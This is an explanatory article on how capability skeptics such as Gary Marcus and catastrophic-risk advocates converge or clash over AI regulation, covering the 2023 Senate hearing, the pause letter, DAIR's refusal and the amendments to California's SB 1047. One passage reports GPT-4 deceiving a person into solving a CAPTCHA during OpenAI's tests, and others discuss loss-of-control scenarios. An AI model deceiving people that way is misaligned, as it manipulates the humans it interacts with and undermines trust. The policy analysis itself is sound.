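# Critics of AI hype as allies of AI safety advocates in fights over regulation

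## What capability skeptics and catastrophic-risk advocates believe

Since 2023, some well-known critics of hype about artificial intelligence (AI) have signed some of the same letters and supported some of the same bills as people who fear an AI catastrophe. The two groups disagree about how good the technology is and where it is heading. The most prominent case was in 2024, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Other critics who were at least as skeptical of AI companies' claims opposed it.

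### The groups and their overlap

Capability skeptics, such as Marcus, think that current AI methods, especially large language models (LLMs), are much less able or reliable than their makers claim, or will not soon lead to human-level AI. LLMs, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are milder skeptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control of it. According to NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, regards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most mental tasks) as a convenient fiction, and worries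 more about a society that leaves its thinking to machines.

Catastrophic-risk advocates campaign for rules chiefly to prevent mass-casualty events, loss of control over AI, or human extinction. The most famous is Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early research on neural networks. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Hinton as ranking bias and discrimination, which he also calls urgent, below the chance that digital intelligence will replace humanity at the top. Another advocate is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI. In *AI #197* (December 2026), he wrote that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in most or all mental tasks) without a good plan for what follows, even if it shares human goals.

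AI ethics critics form a third group, concerned mainly with harm AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation of workers. Many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, dismissing existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The linguist Emily Bender has suggested that elites dwell on extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them. It is uncertain whether such talk draws attention away from other causes. Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023 that suggest it does not. In one, AI ethics gained attention and resources after that spring's extinction warnings, though he admits that the study has many confounders. In the other, people who had read about AI safety became more willing to support work on present harms.

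"Capability skeptic" describes a belief about the technology, while "catastrophic-risk advocate" and "AI ethics critic" describe a worry, so one person can fit more than one label. Many AI ethics critics are also capability skeptics. A skeptic can also fear mass death, as Marcus does in some of his writing. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) lists seven questions that divide people in the field, including whether uncontrollable AI could cause extinction, whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, and whether intelligence can be quantified. Plenty of people hold combinations of answers that fit neither the "ethics" nor the "safety" stereotype. According to the same paper, both camps believe that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and both are concerned about competitive pressure and weak accountability. These shared views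 can support a good deal of cooperation on regulation.

### Gary Marcus

Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. In his early research, he studied children's errors such as "breaked" and "goed" for evidence of how the mind uses rules. He also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and later co-founded a robotics firm.

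Marcus has criticized deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on examples, since at least 2012. In a *New Yorker* article that year, he likened it to a better ladder that would not necessarily reach the moon, a line he repeated in slides prepared for the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office in 2023. He wants hybrids that join neural networks to symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and conventional programming. According to Infobae's *La gran mentira de la IA* (2026), he now says that AI companies have built such hybrids since late 2023, by surrounding their models with ordinary software, but will not admit it.

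Gary Marcus has been just as persistent on policy. In the autumn of 2026, he told PBS News that AI companies could not police themselves (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). A week later, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his prediction that AI would cause deaths.

### Four separate questions

People arguing about AI policy often conflate four questions: how capable AI is now, how fast it will improve, how dangerous it is at a given level of capability, and what the law should do. Answering one settles much less about the others than people tend to assume.

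In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, and 99 percent when the testers connected it to the puzzles through different software. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He denied that it proved AGI, expected it to stumble on open-ended real-world tasks, and named robustness as the key unknown. By then he doubted AI's reliability more than its peak performance, and a blanket claim that AI is weak would have been hard to reconcile with the scores. He also felt vindicated, because the testers reported that Astra built symbolic models of the puzzles, much as he had long urged. A less sympathetic reader might reply that his position is hard to disprove if he blames failures on neural networks and credits successes to symbols.

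Skeptics and catastrophic-risk advocates often forecast different things when they discuss the speed of AI. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though they might not. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through workplaces and institutions. They cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. They also note that factories took nearly forty years to get much productivity out of electric power, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it. Their argument is meant to hold even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. Both forecasts could therefore be right if laboratories built astonishing systems while the wider economy stayed fairly ordinary.

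Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported that Marcus told a conference in December 2025 that language models would probably never deliver the promised revolution, but that AGI could. He also said that nobody can really align LLMs, meaning make them reliably pursue what people intend. Catastrophic-risk advocates make the same complaint.

The case for extinction risk depends little on how good today's systems are. Häggström breaks it into three claims: a machine could vastly exceed humans in the skills relevant to taking over the world; people can build one in the not-too-distant future; and such a machine may develop goals at odds with human welfare unless its makers take great care. People who think current chatbots are poor can still accept all three, though they would probably feel less urgency about the second.

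The remaining issue is how dangerous AI is at a given level of ability, and weak systems can do harm. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own checks, but Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. A more capable tool would have been safer. One cause of the failures was an error in the training data, which included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. That information is partly a record of the diagnosis the model was supposed to make, and it isn't available when a warning would be useful.

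In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), Marcus wrote that his near-term worry was "mediocre AI" that is unreliable and widely deployed, rather than superintelligent machines. He argued that risk depends on power, which in practice often means access, since one fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He noted that a start-up called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate more or less any software. He also thought criminals and terrorists could use such models to cause mass deaths, possibly through nuclear war or an engineered pathogen, though he put no serious probability on it. A few months later, he told the Taipei Times (2023) that extinction did not much concern him "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough.

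Capability skeptics and catastrophic-risk advocates can see different dangers in the same incident. In tests that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. Marcus took this as a warning about what a bad actor could do with the model. Häggström took it as an early sign of a skill that a larger model might one day use for goals of its own, since a system that can manipulate people would not need a robot body to pursue them. The two readings justify some of the same precautions but lead to different views of how much people should give up to guard against the model itself.

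### The kinds of rule at issue

Five kinds of rule come up repeatedly. Safety testing requires developers to check models for dangerous abilities or behavior, usually before release, and sometimes to let outsiders check too. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which courts usually enforce after the harm has happened. Incident reporting requires companies to tell an authority when something has gone wrong or, in some versions, nearly gone wrong. Licensing forbids companies to release a system, or even to build it, without a regulator's permission, which can be withdrawn. A pause stops work on more capable systems for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. The best-known proposal for a pause is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than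 GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Marcus and Elon Musk.

Liability, licensing and a pause require the state to know different things. A court in a liability case examines an injury that has already occurred. A licensing authority has to judge in advance whether a system will cause an injury, and a pause depends on a judgment about systems that nobody has built yet.

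At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Marcus that regulatory agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and asked why not simply let injured people sue. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, including in copyright, but he wanted to keep lawsuits as a tool. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) reprints the exchange and defends the same position against investors who now offer liability as a substitute for regulation. He cites Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who observed that cars, planes, drugs and financial services are all subject to government standards, verification, incident reporting and liability at once.

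### Why skeptics can reach opposite conclusions

Doubts about AI's capabilities can support regulation or count against it. Rules look urgent if companies are connecting unreliable AI to everything, but special rules for AI may look needless, and perhaps harmful, if it is a tool of limited powers. Narayanan and Kapoor roughly take the second view. They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic intervention, and that measures designed to contain a superintelligence would concentrate the technology in a few hands, making matters much worse if no superintelligence is coming. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is.

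They also doubt that the model is the right place to stop misuse. When a user requests a persuasive email, the model has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would rather improve spam filters, browsers and staff training.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, extend the case to licensing and limits on release. They argue that an intervention needs a stronger justification when it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens toolmakers instead of wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also argue that keeping dangerous capabilities scarce would require government control over which models companies may publish, and that others would catch up within a few months at most. They concede that slow adoption, though it protects the labor market, does not protect against attackers, who can use a new capability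 without waiting for any organization to adapt.

Both authors support some regulation, including transparency requirements, audits, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and rules for particular uses of AI such as medical devices. People who consider AI a normal technology can also favor strict regulation. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, speaking in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, accepts that AI is normal and concludes that governments should treat the dominant cloud-computing companies somewhat as they once treated railroads, by barring them from discriminating among customers and, if necessary, breaking them up.

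Marcus disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor largely about how institutions behave. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, which would keep unreliable systems out of critical roles. They cite the sepsis tool as evidence that safety problems slow adoption in critical settings. Marcus sees companies granting access first and finding the faults later. The sepsis case partly supports both views, because the tool's poor results give hospitals good reason to be wary of the next one, but it did reach patients.

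This difference began to have practical consequences in 2024. Advocates of AI safety had organized years earlier, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people who doubted catastrophic risk came together as a camp largely during the debate over California's AI bill. Marcus sided with the safety advocates on the same bill.

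## First proposals for a common front, and the critics who refused, 2016 to 2024

Calls for an alliance over AI policy predate both ChatGPT and SB 1047. Most came from academics who wanted to unite people worried about AI's present harms with people worried about its distant future. These proposals rarely treated capability skeptics as a separate group, although many people worried about present harms doubted that very advanced AI was coming. Seth Baum (2016), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody had to choose between the two concerns, because some actions would address both.

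### Reconciling the near term and the long term

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, developed the idea of a common front at length. He called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". His presentists included Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who had written in the *New York Times* that worry about superintelligence distracted from the sexism and racism already built into algorithms. They also included the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

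Baum thought that many futurists start from ethics, while presentists start from the technology in front of them. These futurists reason that if all lives count equally and most lives are still to come, anything that could change humanity's whole course deserves attention first, and AI is one candidate alongside nuclear war and global warming. Many AI researchers among the presentists also resent talk of superintelligence because their field has been through cycles of hype and disillusionment, and they fear for its respectability. Baum found it ironic that a belief in human equality leads some people to fight racial bias in criminal sentencing and others to neglect it in favor of future generations.

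Baum proposed a different division, between "societalists," who care about AI's effects on society, now or later, and "intellectualists," who build AI for its own sake. Societalists could work together to make concern for society normal among AI researchers, to solve technical problems that matter at any level of capability, and to build expertise and institutions in government. Baum advised them to emphasize near-term issues because researchers and officials were more willing to listen to those, and he expected some of the people they won over to start caring about the long term. A presentist could reasonably see this as a plan to recruit people to the long-term cause.

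Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people focused on the long term should care about today's policies and collaborations, because these could significantly affect what happens later. People focused on the short term, in turn, could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, questioned the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They wanted researchers to state separately how capable a system they had in mind, what impacts they expected, and how certain and how extreme those impacts were. Their scheme can describe somebody like Marcus, who doubts the capabilities but still expects serious harm.

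Charlotte Stix of Eindhoven University of Technology and Matthijs Maas of the University of Cambridge made the proposal that came closest to a political strategy. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), they assumed that experts influence policy more when they act together, and looked for support in the history of other technologies. Nanotechnology researchers feuded publicly in 2003 and arguably lost a chance to engage politicians on responsible development. Biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, and informed the political debate that followed. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

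Three cases can't establish much, and in the missile case the scientists already agreed on the policy they wanted. But apart from the history, Stix and Maas worried that if the two camps kept quarreling in public, officials might come to treat them as competing interest groups rather than as experts with a common purpose. Meanwhile, other people would shape how politicians thought about AI, perhaps leading them to see it as an arms race.

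### How an incompletely theorized agreement works

Stix and Maas took their method from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) asked how a society can have law when its members disagree sharply about basic values. Much of his answer was that people often make "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they accept a particular result, and a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper theory. One person wants to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another because they keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant may turn out to be a medicine, but all three can support the same law. Similarly, people defend strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if they were careful, on grounds of economic efficiency, fair distribution or basic rights.

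Sunstein contrasted this with the more familiar situation where people share a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. The philosopher John Rawls had hoped that people with different worldviews could agree on abstract principles of justice. Sunstein was more interested in people who could not agree on such principles but could still agree on how to decide a case.

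The method starts with a concrete decision, such as whether to adopt a certain rule. If the participants disagree about a principle, Sunstein (1995) writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, they move to something more particular instead of arguing it out. They may have to do so several times before they reach a rule that everyone can accept. They then justify the rule with the least ambitious reason that will support it, and keep their own theories. Sunstein thought this suited judges, who have many cases and little time. He also thought it respectful, since nobody has to attack another person's deepest commitments to get a decision.

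Suppose a legislature is considering a rule requiring AI developers to report serious malfunctions. A capability skeptic might support it because she expects the products to fail often, and a catastrophic-risk advocate because a small failure could give warning of a much larger one. The legislature can justify the rule by saying that officials can't respond to failures they never hear about, and neither supporter has to say how close superintelligence is.

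Stix and Maas recommended the method where a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They acknowledged that others might dispute whether AI meets either condition. They suggested starting with four areas: norms for publishing research open to misuse, military uses of AI, disinformation, and technology that lets companies or governments steer what people see and think. Motives differ especially widely in the last area, where some people want to protect citizens from commercial surveillance today and others fear that one generation will use such tools to impose its values on all later ones. On military AI, activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together for years, along with the Future of Life Institute.

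### Where such agreements break

Stix and Maas acknowledged that the parties to an incompletely theorized agreement may not know when the argument they skipped about fundamentals will return. If economists found strict liability wasteful, a supporter who valued efficiency would drop it, but one who saw it as a matter of rights would not. AI could quickly revive such disagreements. Two groups might agree to limit the size of AI models, one to save electricity and the other to delay superintelligence. If somebody then built a small but extremely dangerous model, the second group would want a different rule and the first would see no reason to change.

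Two groups that agree on a policy early can also end their discussion before finding another that both might have preferred. Stix and Maas therefore regarded the method as a stopgap and thought the deeper debate would eventually have to happen.

They worried most about vagueness. A government can carry out a certification scheme with specified safety tests. Almost anyone can sign a sentence like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", and it commits them to very little. Parties who agree only on that sentence hide their differences and get no policy. Sunstein's examples suggest that vague language can still be useful. Legislators could often create a regulatory agency only by agreeing that its rules should be "reasonable" or "feasible", and leaving others to decide what that meant. The important difference is probably that an agency has the power to fill in the details,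 while a code of AI ethics usually gives nobody that power.

Sunstein also noted in a footnote that bargaining gets more complicated when each person wants to write his own rationale into the law. Campaigners are more likely than judges to want this, because they often care as much about spreading their view of AI as about any one rule.

### Marcus and Altman before the Senate

Senator Hawley asked Marcus about lawsuits on May 16, 2023, at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The other witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Marcus was known for criticizing the kind of system Altman sold, but he and Altman asked for some of the same things.

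Altman mainly asked for licensing. In PBS's *The future of AI*, he tells the senators that he would create an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke licenses and would ensure that companies met safety standards. Gizmodo (2023) reported that Altman and several senators seemed to want this agency to be separate from existing regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, and that Marcus also supported a new agency.

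Marcus gave his own list of reforms when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to name two or three they would make if king or queen for a day. Kennedy told them to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, deliberately or not. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* records that Marcus first proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of medicines, and then a nimble agency to monitor systems after deployment. Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) adds that he wanted this agency to be able to recall flawed systems. If a company was going to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it".

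Altman and Marcus both wanted a new federal body that could examine AI systems and withdraw permission or products. Altman wanted it to cover systems above a certain level of capability, while Marcus wanted it to cover systems that would reach many people, which fits his view that mediocre AI does harm when companies deploy it widely. An unreliable chatbot with 100 million users would need Marcus's review but might fall below Altman's threshold. A very powerful model that stayed inside a laboratory might need a license under Altman's plan, since he spoke of licensing any "effort", but Marcus's review would not apply until the company prepared to release it widely.

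They also differed about whom to trust. In his prepared remarks, which TIME published as *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech*, Marcus recalled that OpenAI had begun with a promise to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Seven years later, he said, it was largely beholden to Microsoft. He accepted that the companies had to be involved, but he wanted independent scientists to be directly involved in evaluating problems and solutions. TechCrunch asked him afterwards whether everyone with the right knowledge already worked for a company. He estimated that 100,000 computer scientists had some relevant expertise, and said that not all of them worked for Google or Microsoft. Marcus was interested in a role in the new body, while Altman, according to a Fox News headline, had turned down the job of top AI regulator because he loved his current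 job.

Marcus was vaguer about the international side. At the hearing he called for a global body, which PBS compared to those that regulate nuclear research, and he told TechCrunch that it should be neutral and presumably nonprofit. A nonprofit probably couldn't order a product recall, so he seems to have had at least two institutions in mind. Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, doubted that Congress could respond quickly enough or with enough expertise. Marcus (2023) similarly described the speed of AI relative to the speed of government as the fundamental challenge in *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers to the senators that June. That is an argument for an agency that can write and revise rules without a new statute each time.

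Part of what happened at the hearing fit Sunstein's account. A skeptic and an AI executive supported the same institution for different reasons, and neither had to persuade the other about how good the technology was. But they had not settled which systems the institution would cover, and that would have to be specified in a bill.

### The refusal

Other capability skeptics had already turned down a common front. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague wrote a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which described language models as systems that stitch words together without understanding them. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its pause letter. The four replied three days later in a statement for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded.

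DAIR (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations. The 2021 paper had already proposed ways to mark synthetic media, and DAIR also agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide such matters. But it argued that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points. The pause letter warned of "powerful digital minds", and DAIR objected that such language persuades people to trust chatbots uncritically and makes the machine appear responsible for what it does, when the responsibility lies with the people who built it.

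The same statement listed harms that the pause letter had not addressed, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. It called for laws requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and be accountable for their products' output. It also said the people most affected should have a say, including artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems.

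In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also objected that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She said that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted, and that its account of AI benefited the institute's supporters. She called ignoring harms that were already happening "a privilege that some of us don't have".

These objections expose a difficulty in applying Sunstein's method to AI. Somebody who wants to save a rare plant for its own sake loses nothing when a neighbor wants to save it for medicine. The critics who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" thought the other side's reasons were harmful because they spread the companies' inflated claims, a fault that some critics call "criti-hype". In their view, joining the campaign would have added to the harm. The Future of Life Institute had also made agreement harder by putting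 its most disputed beliefs into the letter it asked people to sign. A letter limited to disclosure and the labeling of synthetic media might have won these critics' support, since they were asking for both.

Marcus signed the pause letter even though he too thought that companies exaggerated what language models could do, so doubt about the technology alone can't explain the refusal. The DAIR statement objected to the Future of Life Institute's whole project as well as its forecast. It attacked "longtermism", the view that affecting the far future should be a leading moral priority, as a dangerous ideology that ignores people suffering now.

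Bender went further that summer in *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (2023), which described two conversations with journalists who had asked her about a split between "AI safety" and "AI ethics". In the opening, republished by the technology site OODA Loop, she characterized the first group's fears as "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs' going rogue" and the second group's subject as actual harm. She objected to treating the two as sides in one debate. In her view, they had never been a single body that could split, so calling their disagreement a schism invents a shared history and suggests that they ought to get back together.

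This is a fair criticism of Baum's vocabulary, since "reconciliation" does suggest a broken friendship. It is weaker against Stix and Maas, because an incompletely theorized agreement needs no common past. People can support the same endangered-species law without ever having met. Bender's more serious objection was to the idea that the two groups deserve equal standing. If one group is studying real injuries and the other fears a fantasy, a compromise between them gives the fantasy too much credit.

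### Replies to the refusal

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, published that December, responded to critics who rejected cooperation. Its authors believed that these critics were a minority and that many people would support it in return for reasonable concessions. Some AI ethics critics wanted safety advocates to acknowledge that talk of extinction, whether or not the danger is real, benefits technology companies and so helps them do harm. The claim that only a minority rejected cooperation is hard to check because the paper withheld its references to those who did, along with several other references, to protect individuals and keep attention on the wider conflict.

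The same paper warned that public fights had weakened the response to climate change and COVID-19. It argued that a community is less likely to fall into destructive conflict if some members hold unexpected combinations of views, because those members can help each side understand the other. Marcus is an obvious candidate for that role.

Safety advocates, for their part, complained that AI ethics critics dismissed the possibility of uncontrollable AI with ridicule instead of good arguments. Calling a language model "spicy autocorrect", for instance, does not show that it couldn't be turned into a dangerous autonomous agent. Safety advocates also resented the charge that their worries were fundamentally rooted in racism or eugenics, which they thought lumped together distinct ideas and groups of people. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* cites Bender's essay for this charge.

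*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), by Sætra and the philosopher John Danaher, recommends separating the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk. Whether an AI system could escape control is a question of evaluation, while who gains money or influence when people discuss that risk is a question of politics. The distinction is sound. A company could profit from a warning that happened to be true, so evidence about corporate motives can't settle whether the danger is real. The distinction would not have satisfied the DAIR authors, though, because they disputed the evaluation too.

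The replies made a stronger case for conversation than for any particular campaign. Critics can discuss an audit rule with someone who believes "digital minds" exist without sharing that belief, but Bender and her colleagues had reasonable grounds to refuse to sign a letter that warns of such minds.

### Arnold and Toner's list

In August 2024, when SB 1047 was already before California's legislature, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner made the most practical attempt to find measures that both camps could support. Arnold, an attorney, and Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) addressed "doomers" and "ethicists", roughly the catastrophic-risk advocates and AI ethics critics, and did not ask either group to change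 its mind about extinction.

Their first recommendation was to give government more expertise through higher salaries, faster hiring and proper funding for the agencies involved. Companies can easily outpace or manipulate officials who don't understand AI, whatever those officials are trying to prevent. They also recommended more funding for the science of measuring AI. Companies mostly test their own systems, often by having people probe them for bad behavior in ways that nobody else can reproduce, and marketing departments can choose the most flattering numbers. Better measurement ought to appeal both to capability skeptics, who expect it to show that some claims are exaggerated, and to people who expect it to reveal dangerous abilities.

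Arnold and Toner next suggested independent auditing. Federal agencies could require outside certification for at least some of the AI systems they buy, which would give companies a reason to hire auditors. A public board could supervise the auditors, as one already does for firms that audit public companies' accounts. This is close to what Marcus had wanted from independent scientists, but it relies on private firms and does not require approval before release.

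They proposed a government-funded public system for tracking AI incidents, with investigative powers, because volunteers compiling public reports could not do the job thoroughly. They also wanted developers of high-stakes AI to disclose information such as their training data, internal test results and risk management methods. The DAIR authors had asked for disclosure of training data almost seventeen months earlier, in their statement rejecting the pause letter.

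The last item was liability. Arnold and Toner thought both camps already broadly agreed that developers of "unreasonably risky or harmful AI" should pay for the damage it causes. They pointed to cybersecurity, where unclear responsibility had held back progress for decades before the White House endorsed a similar principle.

The list leaves out both a pause and the licensing that Altman had put at the center of his testimony, which helps make it a plausible common program. Both camps can use the information that audits, disclosure and incident reports produce, while a license or a pause requires deciding which systems are too dangerous to allow. Arnold and Toner acknowledged that their measures were not a comprehensive agenda.

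Proponents of a common front thought that critics of AI hype and AI safety advocates would probably lose if they did not cooperate. While the two camps attacked each other, technology companies and investors were telling Washington that safety rules would stifle innovation and hand leadership to China. One executive had argued against regulating AI until it caused "meaningful harm", and a venture capitalist's manifesto had listed existential risk, technology ethics and social responsibility as enemies. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, most of which stalled. A series of forums led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had produced few concrete recommendations beyond more investment in AI.

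The warning gave the camps a reason to cooperate but did not settle what a law should say. Almost everyone can agree, for example, that a developer should be liable for harm from an "unreasonably" risky system, much as legislators could once agree on "reasonable" regulation. Someone still has to decide what precautions are reasonable, which developers must take them, and whether the state can act before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Toner wanted policymakers to start answering these questions and recommended that they draw on proposals from the states.

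## The course of SB 1047 and what each of its rules assumed

California's SB 1047 was closer to Altman's proposal at the 2023 Senate hearing than to Marcus's. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. It would have regulated the developers of models that took enormous computing power to train, regardless of how many people used them.

Three organizations sponsored the bill, for somewhat different reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI in 2023. Encode Justice organizes young people. Economic Security California worried more about corporate power. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office,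 the group's director, Teri Olle, complained that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the AI market. She praised CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would have created for startups, researchers and community groups. Somebody could support CalCompute without any opinion about extinction, so the sponsors' agreement looked a lot like the kind Sunstein had described.

### Six months of amendments

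The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21, after three committees had approved it with no votes against. Despite this support, legislators kept revising it. FastDemocracy's log of the bill's progress, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists ten amended versions between March and August.

One provision, the "positive safety determination", caused much of the early trouble. Under the text that Wiener introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could make this determination. To do so, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. A developer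 that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. The April 8 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) added some protection for honest mistakes. A developer would still count as compliant if it reported its error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

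The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer can't test a model before it exists. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the objection in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) and agreed that the order of events was confusing. To fix this, the committee removed the exemption in June, so that every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety plan and assess the model's risks. By then, legislators had limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train.

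The last big changes came on August 15, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, influenced them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Anthropic had written to a legislator in July proposing that the state hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Wiener said his amendments took the company's concerns into account. He removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have received developers' safety plans. Developers would instead send the plans to the attorney general.

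He also changed the legal standard. The June version required a developer's safety plan to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The final version required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. The older standard came closer to making a company vouch for the result. Under the newer one, courts would compare the company's conduct with that of a prudent developer, as they already do in negligence cases. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called the amendments more about "optics than substance" and said they did little for universities and open-source developers, who release models for others to download and modify.

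The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30–9. (These are the recorded votes. Wiener's office announced 49–15 and 29–9.) Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, although the bill had become easier on developers in most respects since May.

### What the rules required

The table compares the February text with the text the Legislature sent to Governor Gavin Newsom. The last column addresses whether a person would have needed to think AGI was near to support each rule.

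| Rule | As introduced in February | As passed in August | Did support require a belief that AGI was near? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or the model performed about as well as one that did; no minimum cost | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing; the state could change the number of operations from 2027 | No, but it made most sense if danger grows with scale |
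| Safety protocol | Before training, unless the developer had certified the model as safe | Before training, for every covered model; the developer had to publish it, with redactions | No |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop the model and its copies, in wording that left the reach unclear | Ability to stop training and any copies that the developer controlled | No, though fear of losing control was one reason for it |
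| Audits | Part of the developer's own checks, with outsiders "as appropriate" | An independent audit every year from 2026 | No |
| Whistleblowers | Employees could report violations to the attorney general | Employees, contractors and advisers could also report dangerous models when nobody had broken a rule | No |
| $500 million threshold | Damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model's own criminal conduct | The same figure, with mass casualties as an alternative and tighter definitions | No |
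| Attorney general | Had to sue on reasonable cause; could seek fines before any harm | Could choose whether to sue; fines only for harm or an imminent threat | No |

The threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, or single steps of arithmetic, depended on a contestable forecast. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth as many, so the main duties would not yet have applied to any product on the market. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes Wiener as saying that the bill concerned models that "do not exist today but will exist in the near future".

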